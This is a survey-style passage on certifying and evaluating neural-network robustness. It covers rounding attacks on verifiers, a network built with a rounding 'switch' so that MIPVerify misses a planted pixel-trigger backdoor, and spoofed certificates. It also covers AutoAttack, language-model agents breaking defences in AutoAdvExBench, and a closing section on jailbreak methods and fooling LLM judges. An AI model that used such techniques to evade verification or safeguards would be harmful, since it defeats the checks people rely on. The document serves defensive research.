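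Sun and colleagues found this bias in published training methods. They compared several with plain training on noisy images, then built a method of their own that neglects hard images deliberately. It discards images with a low p_A during training, shows those with large radii more often, and searches for noise that still fools the network on easy images. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, where CAT-RS is the earlier method with the highest average:

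| Training | Average radius | Certified at 0 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 20.6% |
| Neglecting hard images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

The deliberately biased method has the highest average radius but classifies the fewest images correctly at radius 0. On ImageNet, it reproduced 85% to 97% of earlier methods' improvement in average radius over plain training.

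In a review of 13 papers from leading conferences, Sun and colleagues found ten that used a customised model and claimed the best results so far. Seven of these based the claim on the average radius, although they did not improve certified accuracy at every radius.

Sun and colleagues do accept that the field has made progress, and the table shows large gains at radii of 1.0 and above. For a threat model with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, CAT-RS is clearly better than plain training. In an application such as face recognition, however, a high average could hide that the system never recognises certain people.

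Sun and colleagues recommend choosing σ separately for each radius and reporting the best certified accuracy at that radius. When the number of copies may vary, they suggest publishing the distribution of p_A over the test images, so that readers can work out the certified accuracy for any number of copies.

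## How a certificate can be wrong or beside the point

A certificate is a theorem about a network that computes with exact real numbers. The program that classifies images rounds almost every result, so the theorem may not hold for it exactly. The verifier may also contain bugs. Even a correct proof covers only the changes to the input that it was written for, and an attacker may make others.

### Rounding errors

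Computers usually store numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of binary digits and an exponent. A 64-bit number keeps 53 binary digits, so 2^54 + 1 is rounded to 2^54. The order of additions can therefore change the result:

$$(2^{54}+1)-2^{54} = 0, \qquad (2^{54}-2^{54})+1 = 1$$

Rounding errors in ordinary networks are much smaller, and they can invalidate a certificate only if the smallest margin within the budget is very close to zero.

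Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for such cases with MIPVerify, the exact verifier that Tjeng and colleagues built on the mixed-integer encoding. They trained small networks against PGD and used ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Their attack has three steps:

1. Take a test image that the verifier calls robust and dim it until the proof only just succeeds. Changing the brightness by another ten-millionth makes the proof fail.
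2. Use the verifier to find the allowed change that brings the margin closest to zero.
3. Add random changes of up to 2 × 10^-7 to small areas of the result, keeping those that lower the margin, until the network misclassifies it.

They tried this on 32 images from each dataset with five ways of computing the network's convolutions, a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found an adversarial example that the verifier had ruled out. One fast convolution method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

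It was harder to get a false certificate from linear bounds. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones. Its bounds are loose, so an image it certifies usually has a margin much larger than the rounding error.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found violations on unaltered test images. They trained 45 linear classifiers, each of which tells two MNIST digits apart. The exact certified radius of a linear classifier with weights w and constant b is

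$$R = \frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_2}$$

Jin and colleagues moved each image by the certified radius R straight towards the decision boundary, then tried 5,000 variants that differed only in the last binary digits of the pixel changes. For one classifier, this produced a violation on 23.24% of the images. That figure relies on the computer's rounded value for the length of the change. When they used a guaranteed upper limit on the length instead, the highest rate among the 45 classifiers was 0.16%, and 34 had no violations.

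These violations are too small to help an attacker. In one example, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, and a change of length 333.6087764918924 fooled the classifier.

Jin and colleagues warn that subtracting a small safety margin from a certified radius does not always make the radius sound. They built a linear classifier for which the rounding error in the radius reached about 1,000, but its input values were 3.3 billion each and the radius was above 10^16, so the relative error was tiny. For ordinary image networks, a small margin is probably enough in practice, but it does not prove that the radius is sound.

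The attack also worked on an ordinary MNIST network with 100 hidden neurons. Jin and colleagues changed each image in steps of 10^-5 until the label flipped, then ran a mixed-integer verifier at exactly that distance. The verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images (15.8%). They deliberately chose the distance at which the verifier is most likely to be wrong. At a fixed budget, few images would have their nearest adversarial example so close to the limit, so certified accuracy should change much less.

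#### Rounding in randomised smoothing

Jin and colleagues report success rates of up to 21.11% against randomised smoothing, but sampling error may explain most of this. They tried 1,000 altered versions of each image, and the defence classified each version by a vote over noisy copies. Near the edge of the certified radius the vote can be almost even, so one of the 1,000 votes may go the other way by chance. The 21.11% rate came from votes over 100 copies, and it fell to 4.79% with 10,000 copies at the same noise level. The researchers acknowledge that they did not determine how much of the success rate was due to sampling error.

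In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) construct a case in which smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example exists at a distance of 0.8. They also show how to produce false certificates on CIFAR-10 in the same way.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that the noise comes only in multiples of 0.01. Every noisy copy of a pixel with the value 0.50 is a whole number of hundredths, while every noisy copy of a pixel with the value 0.505 falls halfway between two. A base model that uses the third decimal place can always distinguish the two pixels, although the theorem relies on the noise hiding most of the difference. Floating-point addition can leave similar traces in the last digits.

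Normal training does little to make a network use these traces. Voráček and Hein propose a sound version of smoothing that runs at essentially the same speed as the usual version when pixels have a fixed set of levels. Its certificates were very similar to the usual ones on the image classifiers they tested.

### Networks designed to mislead a verifier

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) presents a network whose output depends on rounding. One neuron adds a huge number ω, its negative −ω and 1. When the network runs, it adds the 1 last, so the neuron can return 1. The optimisation software behind MIPVerify can add the numbers in a different order, lose the 1 to rounding and get 0. The neuron therefore works as a switch that stays off during verification but turns on when the network is used.

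The researchers tested 8,500 combinations of settings with three different optimisation programs, and MIPVerify missed the adversarial examples every time. A weight of ω = 2^54 would look suspicious, so they also spread it over 20 or 50 layers, which reduces the typical weight to about 6.5 or 2.1. At this value of ω, more than 92% of the modified networks still fooled MIPVerify with all three programs, and at larger values all of them did.

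Zombori and colleagues then used the switch to add a backdoor to an ordinary MNIST network. The trigger was a value above 0.05 in the top-left pixel, which is black in every MNIST image. The verifier did not detect the backdoor at all. Making tiny random changes to the weights defeats this attack, but the researchers expect that other attacks are possible.

Incomplete verifiers are vulnerable to the same kind of attack. Jia and Rinard built a network that CROWN verifies incorrectly. When neurons are always active, CROWN merges their layer with the next, and calculations with the merged weights round differently from those with the original layers.

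#### Verified and deployed versions

A verifier may handle its own rounding correctly and still produce a proof that doesn't hold for the deployed network, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic. The deployed network may use fewer digits or add numbers in a different order. For example, a neuron that computes (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 returns 1 in 64-bit arithmetic and 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. An attacker can use such a neuron to turn part of a network on or off depending on the machine.

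Networks built this way in 2025 behave as verified in one environment but swap their classes in another. Even verifiers that are sound for exact arithmetic cannot detect this swap, because no calculation about the exact network can determine how a particular machine will round.

These attacks matter when someone certifies a network supplied by a stranger. A developer who verifies their own network still faces some risk, though less. Jia and Rinard cite earlier reports that Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally gave wrong results on large benchmarks without any deliberate attack.

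### Sound arithmetic and its cost

Outward rounding replaces each number with an interval and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up after every operation. With four decimal digits, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.3333 to 0.3334. The lower end of the final interval is then a safe radius despite the rounding. When Jin and colleagues applied this to random linear classifiers, their attack's success rate fell from about 50% to 0%. They left applying it to neural network verifiers for future work.

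Interval arithmetic needs at least twice as many calculations as ordinary arithmetic, but Jia and Rinard expect it to be more practical than exact arithmetic. The proof also has to cover how the deployed program computes its results, because switching to a faster convolution method or a less precise number format can invalidate it. Kaulen and colleagues report that the developers of PyRAT, which came third in the 2025 verification competition, describe it as sound for floating-point arithmetic.

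Exact arithmetic stores numbers as fractions and never rounds. Jia and Rinard think it is unlikely to be fast enough for networks. A proof that relied on it would also hold only if the deployed network used exact arithmetic, and they knew of no deep learning library that offered it.

Their third remedy is to restrict the numbers in the network. If every weight and every neuron's value is a multiple of 1/16, every product is a multiple of 1/256. As long as the accumulated rounding error stays below 1/512, rounding each result to the nearest multiple of 1/256 removes the error, so every machine gets the same answer. However, the developer has to train the network under this restriction, and researchers have studied such training much less than training with ordinary numbers.

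### Bugs in the verifier

Bugs can go unnoticed on difficult cases, because the competition can penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

In the 2023 competition, Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, reported that it had verified every case in a set of vision transformers, and no tool found a counterexample. The result later proved unsound because of a problem with external software that Marabou used.

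Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built a test in which the right answer is known. They trained 26 small networks to contain adversarial examples at chosen places while resisting attacks everywhere else:

1. For each network, generate 20 random inputs with random labels. For ten of them, choose a point near the edge of the allowed region and a wrong label for it.
2. Train the network to give each chosen point its wrong label by only a small margin, because a large margin would make the point easier to find.
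3. Train it at the same time on PGD attacks around all 20 inputs. Keep the last 300 changes found for each input in the training set, so that the network does not forget how to resist them.
4. Attack the finished network with AutoAttack and with PGD using 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps. Keep only the chosen points whose surroundings survive.

Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 remained. On two networks the researchers examined, the hidden points were on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified point, which helps explain why attacks miss them. The other ten inputs for each network have no planted counterexample, so a tool's developers cannot assume that every case has one.

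A tool that reports a proof for any of the 206 cases must be wrong. The counts below follow from the percentages that Zhou and colleagues report:

| Tool | False proofs | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 of 206 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 of 206 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 of 206 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 of 206 | average pooling |
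| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 of 206 | transformers and a tanh network |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 of 186 | |
| PyRAT | 0 of 186 | |

The last two tools do not support transformers, so they had fewer cases.

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools used. An average pooling layer slides a window across the image and averages the values inside it. The library calculated bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, so when it moved by a different amount, the bounds were wrong and the library gave no warning. Checking one tool against the other would not have revealed the error. The developers have since fixed it. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how it works with its optimisation software, but the specific cause is unknown.

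A tool can pass the test without being sound. On the plain convolutional networks, α,β-CROWN certified at most 45% of the cases without planted counterexamples, so it probably also ran out of time on many of the cases with them. Those runs would not reveal a bug that appears only when a proof finishes. The networks are also tiny, with inputs of at most 75 numbers and two classes. The competition now includes a version of the test, and Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 edition had a residual network, a common design in which some connections skip layers.

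Some verifiers write out a proof that a separate program can check, which would catch many bugs of this kind. Zhou and colleagues note that this method works only for the verifier it was built into.

Bugs are a more serious practical risk than rounding errors in ordinary networks. The test cases were artificial, but the bugs were already present in leading tools, and their effect is not limited to images with a margin near zero. Overlapping pooling windows are also common, for example in Inception v3.

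### Certificates for the wrong class

A certificate proves only that a label is stable, so an attacker who has changed an image enough to alter its label may get a valid certificate for the wrong label.

Suppose an original image x has a certified radius R(x) and an altered image x′ has a different label and a certified radius R(x′). Every image within each radius has the same label as the image at its centre, so the two regions cannot overlap:

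$$\|x'-x\|_2 \ \ge\ R(x)+R(x')$$

A large certificate for the wrong class requires a change to the image that is large in the chosen norm, but a person may barely notice it. If the original and altered images each have a certified radius of 0.5, the change must have an ℓ2 length of at least 1. Raising every colour value of a 224 × 224 photograph by 1/255 of its range gives a length of 1.52.

*Breaking Certified Defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduced the Shadow Attack, which does not limit the norm of the perturbation. The attack searches for an image that the classifier confidently puts in a wrong class, while penalising abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, large overall colour shifts and unequal changes to red, green and blue. The result often looks like the original under slightly different lighting. The attack worked on randomised smoothing and on networks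 trained with CROWN-IBP, and the wrong labels often came with certificates as large as those of ordinary images.

These "spoofed" certificates are consistent with the theorems, because the altered images lie outside the certified regions of the originals. But they show that a system should not treat a large certificate as evidence that an input is genuine. The attack requires constructing images but not tampering with the network, so it is more realistic than an attack that depends on a specially designed one.

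### Brightness, rotation and patches

Many ordinary changes are also far outside the usual norm budgets. Shifting an MNIST digit by one pixel turns some black pixels almost white, which is an ℓ∞ change of nearly 1, compared with budgets of 0.1 to 0.3. Lighting and camera angles vary without any attacker, so this limitation affects everyday use as well as security.

A verifier can handle such a change if a formula describes it. Dimming an image multiplies every pixel by the same number, so the verifier only has to search over one unknown. The exact methods for ReLU networks then apply directly. Rotation is harder because the new pixel values come from interpolating between old ones. One approach divides the range of angles into small steps, works out how far each pixel can vary within a step, and computes interval or linear bounds for each step. Smaller steps give tighter bounds but require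 more runs.

Randomised smoothing can also add noise to the rotation angle instead of the pixels. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 degrees and one class gets 99% of the votes, the smoothing formula gives a certified angle of about 23 degrees. This relies on two rotations in a row being equivalent to one rotation by the total angle, but interpolation blurs the image each time and the corners may be lost. A valid certificate has to allow for these errors.

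A patch attack replaces one small area of the image with anything the attacker likes, much like a sticker on a road sign. A 5 × 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image can change 75 colour values completely, an ℓ2 change of up to 8.7. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, protect against this by classifying many narrow strips of the image separately and taking a vote. If the strips are s pixels wide and start at every column, a patch m pixels wide touches at most

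$$m+s-1$$

of them. Each strip it touches can move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, so the result is safe if the winner leads by more than twice this number. For a 5 × 5 patch and strips four pixels wide, the patch touches at most eight of the 32 strips, and a lead of more than 16 votes is enough. The certificate involves no random sampling.

Levine and Feizi certified about 57.6% of CIFAR-10 images against 5 × 5 patches, with about 83.8% accuracy on unaltered images. These certificates do not cover small changes across the whole image, which can affect every strip of the image at once. Robustness to changes without a precise mathematical description, such as snow or an unfamiliar viewpoint, is much harder to certify.

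## Evaluation standards for attacks, certificates and reporting

Other people can check a robustness claim only if they know what would refute it and have the materials to test it. To check an accuracy measured under attack, they need the threat model, the network's weights, the code for the whole defence and the settings of every attack. The best-known rules for such tests are in a checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019, after many defences had failed. Researchers still rely on it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, cites it when explaining how the study measured robustness.

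Carlini and colleagues call the items on their list "neither necessary nor sufficient". A worthless defence could satisfy all of them, while adversarial training with PGD, one of the strongest defences, does not satisfy them all. They included each item because it would have exposed the fault in several published evaluations.

### The 2019 checklist

Stating a threat model keeps robustness claims falsifiable. The threat model should also fit the purpose of the test. A spam filter whose attackers cannot see the model needs a different evaluation from a self-driving car whose developers want to know the worst case. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for assuming an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner tested detectors against such an attacker in 2017, but only to show that some failed even under that assumption, and they now discourage others from citing that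 work to justify it.

A defence can pass an evaluation simply because existing attacks do not suit it, and attacking adaptively prevents this. Researchers tuned the standard attacks on earlier defences, so the default settings may work badly on a new one. Developers should ask why their defence might stop an attack, then change the attack to get around it. The attack must also cover the complete system, including any detector or cleaning step. A useful test is to remove the parts that are supposed to provide robustness and attack what is left. If the network still looks robust, something else is probably blocking the attack.

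Checking convergence prevents developers from mistaking an unfinished attack for a failed one. An attack has converged when further steps find no more adversarial examples, so Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the result changes. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps. Attacks that only query the network may need more than 100,000 queries. In some cases, researchers have needed a million gradient steps. A defence that withstands 100 steps but not 1,000 has little value, because hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

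Removing the limit on the perturbation budget tests whether an attack works. With no limit, the attacker can replace a cat with a photograph of a dog, so the attack is faulty if accuracy doesn't fall to zero. Some robustness claims are impossible even at a finite budget. For a typical MNIST digit, the nearest image with a different label is within an ℓ2 distance of 9, so no accurate classifier can have a typical safe distance larger than that.

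Several other checks compare two results that should come out in a known order. Earlier evaluations would have failed them:

| Expected result | Case that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| More attack steps do not lower accuracy further | Logit pairing, where accuracy fell significantly between 20 and 100 steps |
| A larger budget never raises accuracy | A ballot classifier, where accuracy rose from 16.8% to 64.7% |
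| An unlimited budget brings accuracy to zero | Another ballot classifier, which kept 100% at 255/255 |
| White-box attacks do more damage than transferred ones | Thermometer encoding, with 80% under the white-box attack and 67% under the transferred one |
| Attacks with gradients do more damage than attacks without | Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network under ℓ2 attacks |

Carlini and colleagues also ask developers to combine attacks image by image. An image counts as robust only if it survives every attack a:

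$$\text{attacked accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{a}\ \mathbf{1}\left[\text{image } i \text{ survives attack } a\right]$$

Suppose a model classifies 600 of 1,000 images correctly under one attack and 620 under another, but only 500 correctly in both cases. Its accuracy under attack is 50%, because the attacker can use either attack on each image. Reporting only the stronger attack would give 60%.

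Developers should report their defence's accuracy on unaltered images and, for a detector, how many ordinary images it rejects at each setting. They should compare their defence with earlier ones using the accuracy those keep under the strongest known attack. If a later attack reduced a defence's accuracy from 99% to 80%, the figure to beat is 80%. They should also release the code and the exact network they tested. When Athalye and colleagues re-examined the 2018 conference defences, rebuilding them took five times as long as evaluating them. Independent re-evaluations are scarce, at about one for every ten papers that propose a defence.

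### AutoAttack

Developers who tried to follow the checklist still made mistakes, largely because they had to tune the attacks themselves. Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack, which they describe in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

1. APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss. It runs once for 100 steps and accepts any wrong label.
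2. APGD with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. It runs nine times per image, each time aiming for a different one of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label. It also tries nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's scores but not its gradients. It makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

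The order saves time, since each attack needs to run only on the images that survived the ones before it.

APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed region. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far. It also halves the step size if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not changed at that check. The attack therefore searches widely at first and over a smaller area later. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of six versions of ordinary PGD on 32 of 43 networks.

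The loss in the second attack is a variant of the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{j\ne y} z_j}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 8 and 2, the loss is −2/8, or −0.25. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves it at −0.25. The formula needs at least three classes, so it does not apply to two-class networks such as the ballot classifiers.

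Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, taken from recent papers. For all but one, accuracy was lower than the developers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, the developers had reported accuracy 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack found, but they had needed 180 restarts of a 200-step attack to get that result. Some developers had tested only part of the test set, and the choice of images may explain the smallest differences but not the large ones.

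No single attack was reliable. The table gives results at budgets of about 8/255 for five CIFAR-10 networks, which come from Mądry et al., Pang et al., Chan et al., Xiao et al., and Wang and Zhang.

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Pang | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
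| Chan | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| Xiao | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Wang and Zhang | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% | 58.6% |

On Pang's network, the attack with cross-entropy left 89.48% of images correctly classified, while two of the other attacks left none. FAB had no effect on Xiao's network but was the strongest single attack on Wang and Zhang's. APGD with the DLR loss was the most dependable, never leaving accuracy more than 12 percentage points higher than the best attack did. On MNIST, Square Attack did at least as well as the three gradient-based attacks on all nine networks, which suggests that many of those networks mask their gradients to some extent.

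For defences with random components, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with 20 gradients averaged at every step. They left out one of its attacks, FAB, because it returns images so close to the decision boundary that the defence may classify them correctly on the next random draw. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than reported in all nine cases, by more than 10 points in seven of them. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, not as a replacement for adaptive attacks.

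### RobustBench

For *RobustBench*, Croce, Hein and their colleagues run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the developers' figures. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and the ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. If another attack reduces a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the ranking lists that figure too.

A network must satisfy three conditions to enter:

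- Its gradients are generally not zero. This rules out defences that round the input, for example.
- It makes no random choices when it classifies an image.
- It does not run an optimisation loop during classification, as Defense-GAN does.

Defences that break these rules often make standard attacks fail without becoming much more robust, and each one needs its own attack to be tested properly. Developers must also publish a paper and share the network's weights, though not necessarily with the public. The organisers may temporarily list a network without its weights, marked as unverified.

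The ban on randomness excludes randomised smoothing and most diffusion-based purification, so a defence's absence from the ranking does not indicate its quality. AutoAttack's good record on the ranking also does not show that it is reliable on randomised defences. For example, it greatly overestimated the robustness of "Ensemble everything everywhere", which adds random noise.

AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of a network that satisfies all three conditions. Xiao's network had a reported accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.50%. Square Attack had done much better on it than the gradient-based attacks, so the organisers ran Square Attack again with 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient-based attacks reached. In 2021, Xiao's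 was the only network on the ranking that triggered this warning.

For ordinary adversarially trained networks, a fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack seems to be enough. Adding another strong attack lowered the accuracy of the three best CIFAR-10 networks of 2021 by only 0.01 to 0.06 percentage points. But developers know which attacks AutoAttack contains, so they can adapt a new defence to it, deliberately or not. Stronger general attacks may also appear. Talluri cites the Margin Decomposition attack by Guo and colleagues, which beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. It targets networks in which one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than the rest and pulls the attack in a poor direction. Talluri does not say how large the differences were, and a lead of 0.05 points would change little.

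RobustBench ranks each network only under the threat model its developers trained it for. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) has similar entry rules but also tests networks outside that threat model, for example with small shifts in pixel positions and changes of colour. It ranks networks separately by average and worst-case results.

### What a certified result should state

RobustBench does not measure certified accuracy, because certified lower bounds are often far below the true robust accuracy of networks that were not trained for certification. Carlini and colleagues, however, prefer a proof where one is possible, and ask developers to check whether any existing verifier can handle their network.

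Checking a certified accuracy requires different details from checking an attack. A verifier's result depends on its version and time limit, so a report should give both, along with the number of undecided images. The verification competition fixes these conditions for all participants. For randomised smoothing, the report should give the noise level, the number of noisy copies and the allowed probability of error. The report should also state whether the proof allows for rounding in the program that users will run.

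The most informative reports give certified and attacked accuracy for the same network. On MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the network that did best under AutoAttack had been trained for certification. It kept 93.96% accuracy under attack, and a verifier had certified 93.32%, so its robust accuracy on the test set lies between those two figures, which are 0.64 percentage points apart.

### Testing the attack

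Most networks have no such lower bound, so a developer whose attack fails needs another way to tell a robust network from a weak attack. Zimmermann and colleagues proposed one in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). They change the network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the attack can find it:

1. Keep the defended network but replace its last layer with a new one that has only two classes.
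2. For each test image, choose another point within the perturbation budget.
3. Train the new last layer to put the image in one class and the chosen point in the other. Adjust it so that random search does not easily find a point in the second class.
4. Run the original attack on the altered network and record how often it succeeds.

To pass the test used by Zimmermann and colleagues, an attack must succeed at least 95% of the time, though a perfect attack would always succeed. The original attack on a defence by Sarkar and colleagues succeeded on only 4% of images. In another case, the attack succeeded every time after the researchers froze layers that should have stayed fixed during classification and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The original attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" also failed this test.

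An attack can pass the test and still be too weak. Some of the original evaluations passed even though later attacks reduced the defence's accuracy further. One possible reason is that the test replaces the last layer, so it could miss a fault that arises there, such as very large logits. Some attacks that failed the test still broke the defence they targeted, so failing does not make an attack useless.

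*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor et al., 2021) describes checks for problems while an attack runs. One indicator is triggered when the gradient is zero at every pixel or the program cannot compute it, which would have caught the fault in defensive distillation. Another samples several points very close to the image and compares their losses. If the losses vary too much, the loss surface is too noisy for gradient steps to be reliable, as it was with "Ensemble everything everywhere". These checks take little computation and point to a particular cause, whereas a low score on Zimmermann and colleagues' test shows only that something is wrong.

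Signs that an attack is working properly do not measure robustness, however. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) found adversarially trained networks with similar loss curves and gradient directions but considerably different accuracy under attack.

Talluri combines several checks in AUTO-ART, a program that screens networks before running slow attacks. One check is a score computed from the network's inner values, which he describes as about 30 times faster. Its rankings had a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81 with AutoAttack's, so the two put about nine out of ten pairs of networks in the same order. The score can help decide what to test first, but it gives no bound on robust accuracy. Talluri also reports that 92% of the cases his program flagged for gradient masking had it. That figure does not measure how many cases the program missed, and missing a case is the more dangerous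 error.

### Attacks by language-model agents

If adaptive attacks need an expert to study each defence, a language model that can read papers and write code might do some of the work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well agents built on such models can do this. Each agent receives a defence's description and code, and must produce images that fool the defence. Scoring is simple because a program can run the defence on the images and count the errors.

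The earlier preprint, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), explains how the team chose the defences. They narrowed 612,495 papers down to 211 that described sufficiently different defences and came with code. Most of the code still did not work after a few hours of effort, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions. The team could reproduce only 46 of the 211 papers (22%), which gave them 51 implementations. Publishing code therefore makes a claim checkable only if other people can run it.

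The benchmark also contains 24 exercise versions from a Google course on evaluating robustness. These implement published ideas as simply and clearly as possible, so comparing them with the real code shows how much the untidiness of real research code matters. The version presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025 gives these success rates:

| Agent | Exercise versions | Real implementations |
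|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two single models did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences as the other, so testing on exercises alone would have hidden most of the difference. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures probably understate what current agents can do.

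Published papers had already shown some of the defences failing, and the models may have seen those papers in training. In the preprint, giving an agent the paper that described the attack did not significantly raise its success rate, so remembering such papers was probably not a large advantage at that time. More capable models might make better use of them. The team also warns that a successful attack in the benchmark does not prove that the defence is ineffective, because some implementations are simplified or use poor settings.

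An agent's failure to break a defence is even weaker evidence that the defence is robust, since the best combination failed on 63% of the real implementations. Developers could still use agents to find faults before publication. These results show that agents can now automate at least some adaptive attacks, although Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate them.

### Official standards and law

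Official documents on robustness define terms, methods and general duties. None of the three that matter most here sets a numerical test.

ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on the robustness of neural networks. Its first part gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. The second, published in 2023, covers formal methods, including exact verifiers and interval and linear bounds. It describes how to state and check a property, but the user has to choose the property, the budget and the share of inputs that must pass.

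NIST AI 100-2, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology updated in 2025, classifies attacks on AI systems and ways to reduce their effects. Talluri calls it the authoritative taxonomy in the field. It helps people describe a threat model in shared terms, but a company cannot pass or fail it.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it lists adversarial examples among the attacks providers may have to guard against. It does not specify a perturbation norm, a perturbation budget or a minimum accuracy. Technical standards are supposed to supply these details, but Talluri cites an analysis by Panfili and colleagues that found legal difficulties in writing those standards.

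The duties for high-risk systems will also apply later than planned. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law came into force on 27 July 2026. The law moved the start to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Until standards define what is sufficient, a provider who reports 60% accuracy under AutoAttack, or 60% certified accuracy, cannot tell from Article 15 whether either figure is enough.

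### Language models

Most of these rules assume that someone can write down the allowed changes and recognise a wrong answer. Both are hard to do when the model being tested is a language model, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Their main example is the jailbreak, a text that gets a model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards.

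For images, the perturbation budget keeps the correct label the same, since turning a cat into a dog and getting the answer "dog" is not an attack. A jailbreak has no original input that it must resemble, because a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the user wrote. The attacker may use role play, a long conversation or a string of nonsense, and some threat models allow changes to the model's weights. A limit on the number of altered words would exclude most of these methods. But without any limit, asking a model to repeat a harmful text counts as a success, although it reveals nothing new.

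It is also difficult to decide whether an attack has produced a harmful answer. Unlike a wrong label, a harmful answer has no formal definition, so researchers often use another language model as the judge. The judge may count any answer that is not a refusal as harmful, and attackers can fool it. If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, it may get a nearly perfect score because both miss the same harmful answers. A model that refuses every request would also score perfectly, so a single accuracy figure is not enough, and the test has to measure usefulness too.

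The search for a worst case is also weaker for text. PGD can follow the gradient by changing pixels slightly, but text consists of separate words or word pieces with nothing in between. Rando and colleagues report that people still find better attacks than automatic methods do, so a failed automatic attack is even weaker evidence of robustness than it is for images. Adaptive testing has lowered the reported robustness of several defences for language models too.

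Certificates face a more basic obstacle here because interval bounds, exact verification and randomised smoothing all prove a stated property over a stated set of inputs, and researchers can rarely state the property or the set. Companies also change their models without notice, so a second team may not be able to test the same system.

Rando and colleagues discuss several opposing views. One is that preventing jailbreaks may be easier than classifying images robustly, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, which makes this requirement hard to define or test. Another view is that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true of typical attacks but see little improvement in the worst case. Their evidence is that most models still fail under some attack,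 which shows that the problem remains but not how fast it is shrinking.

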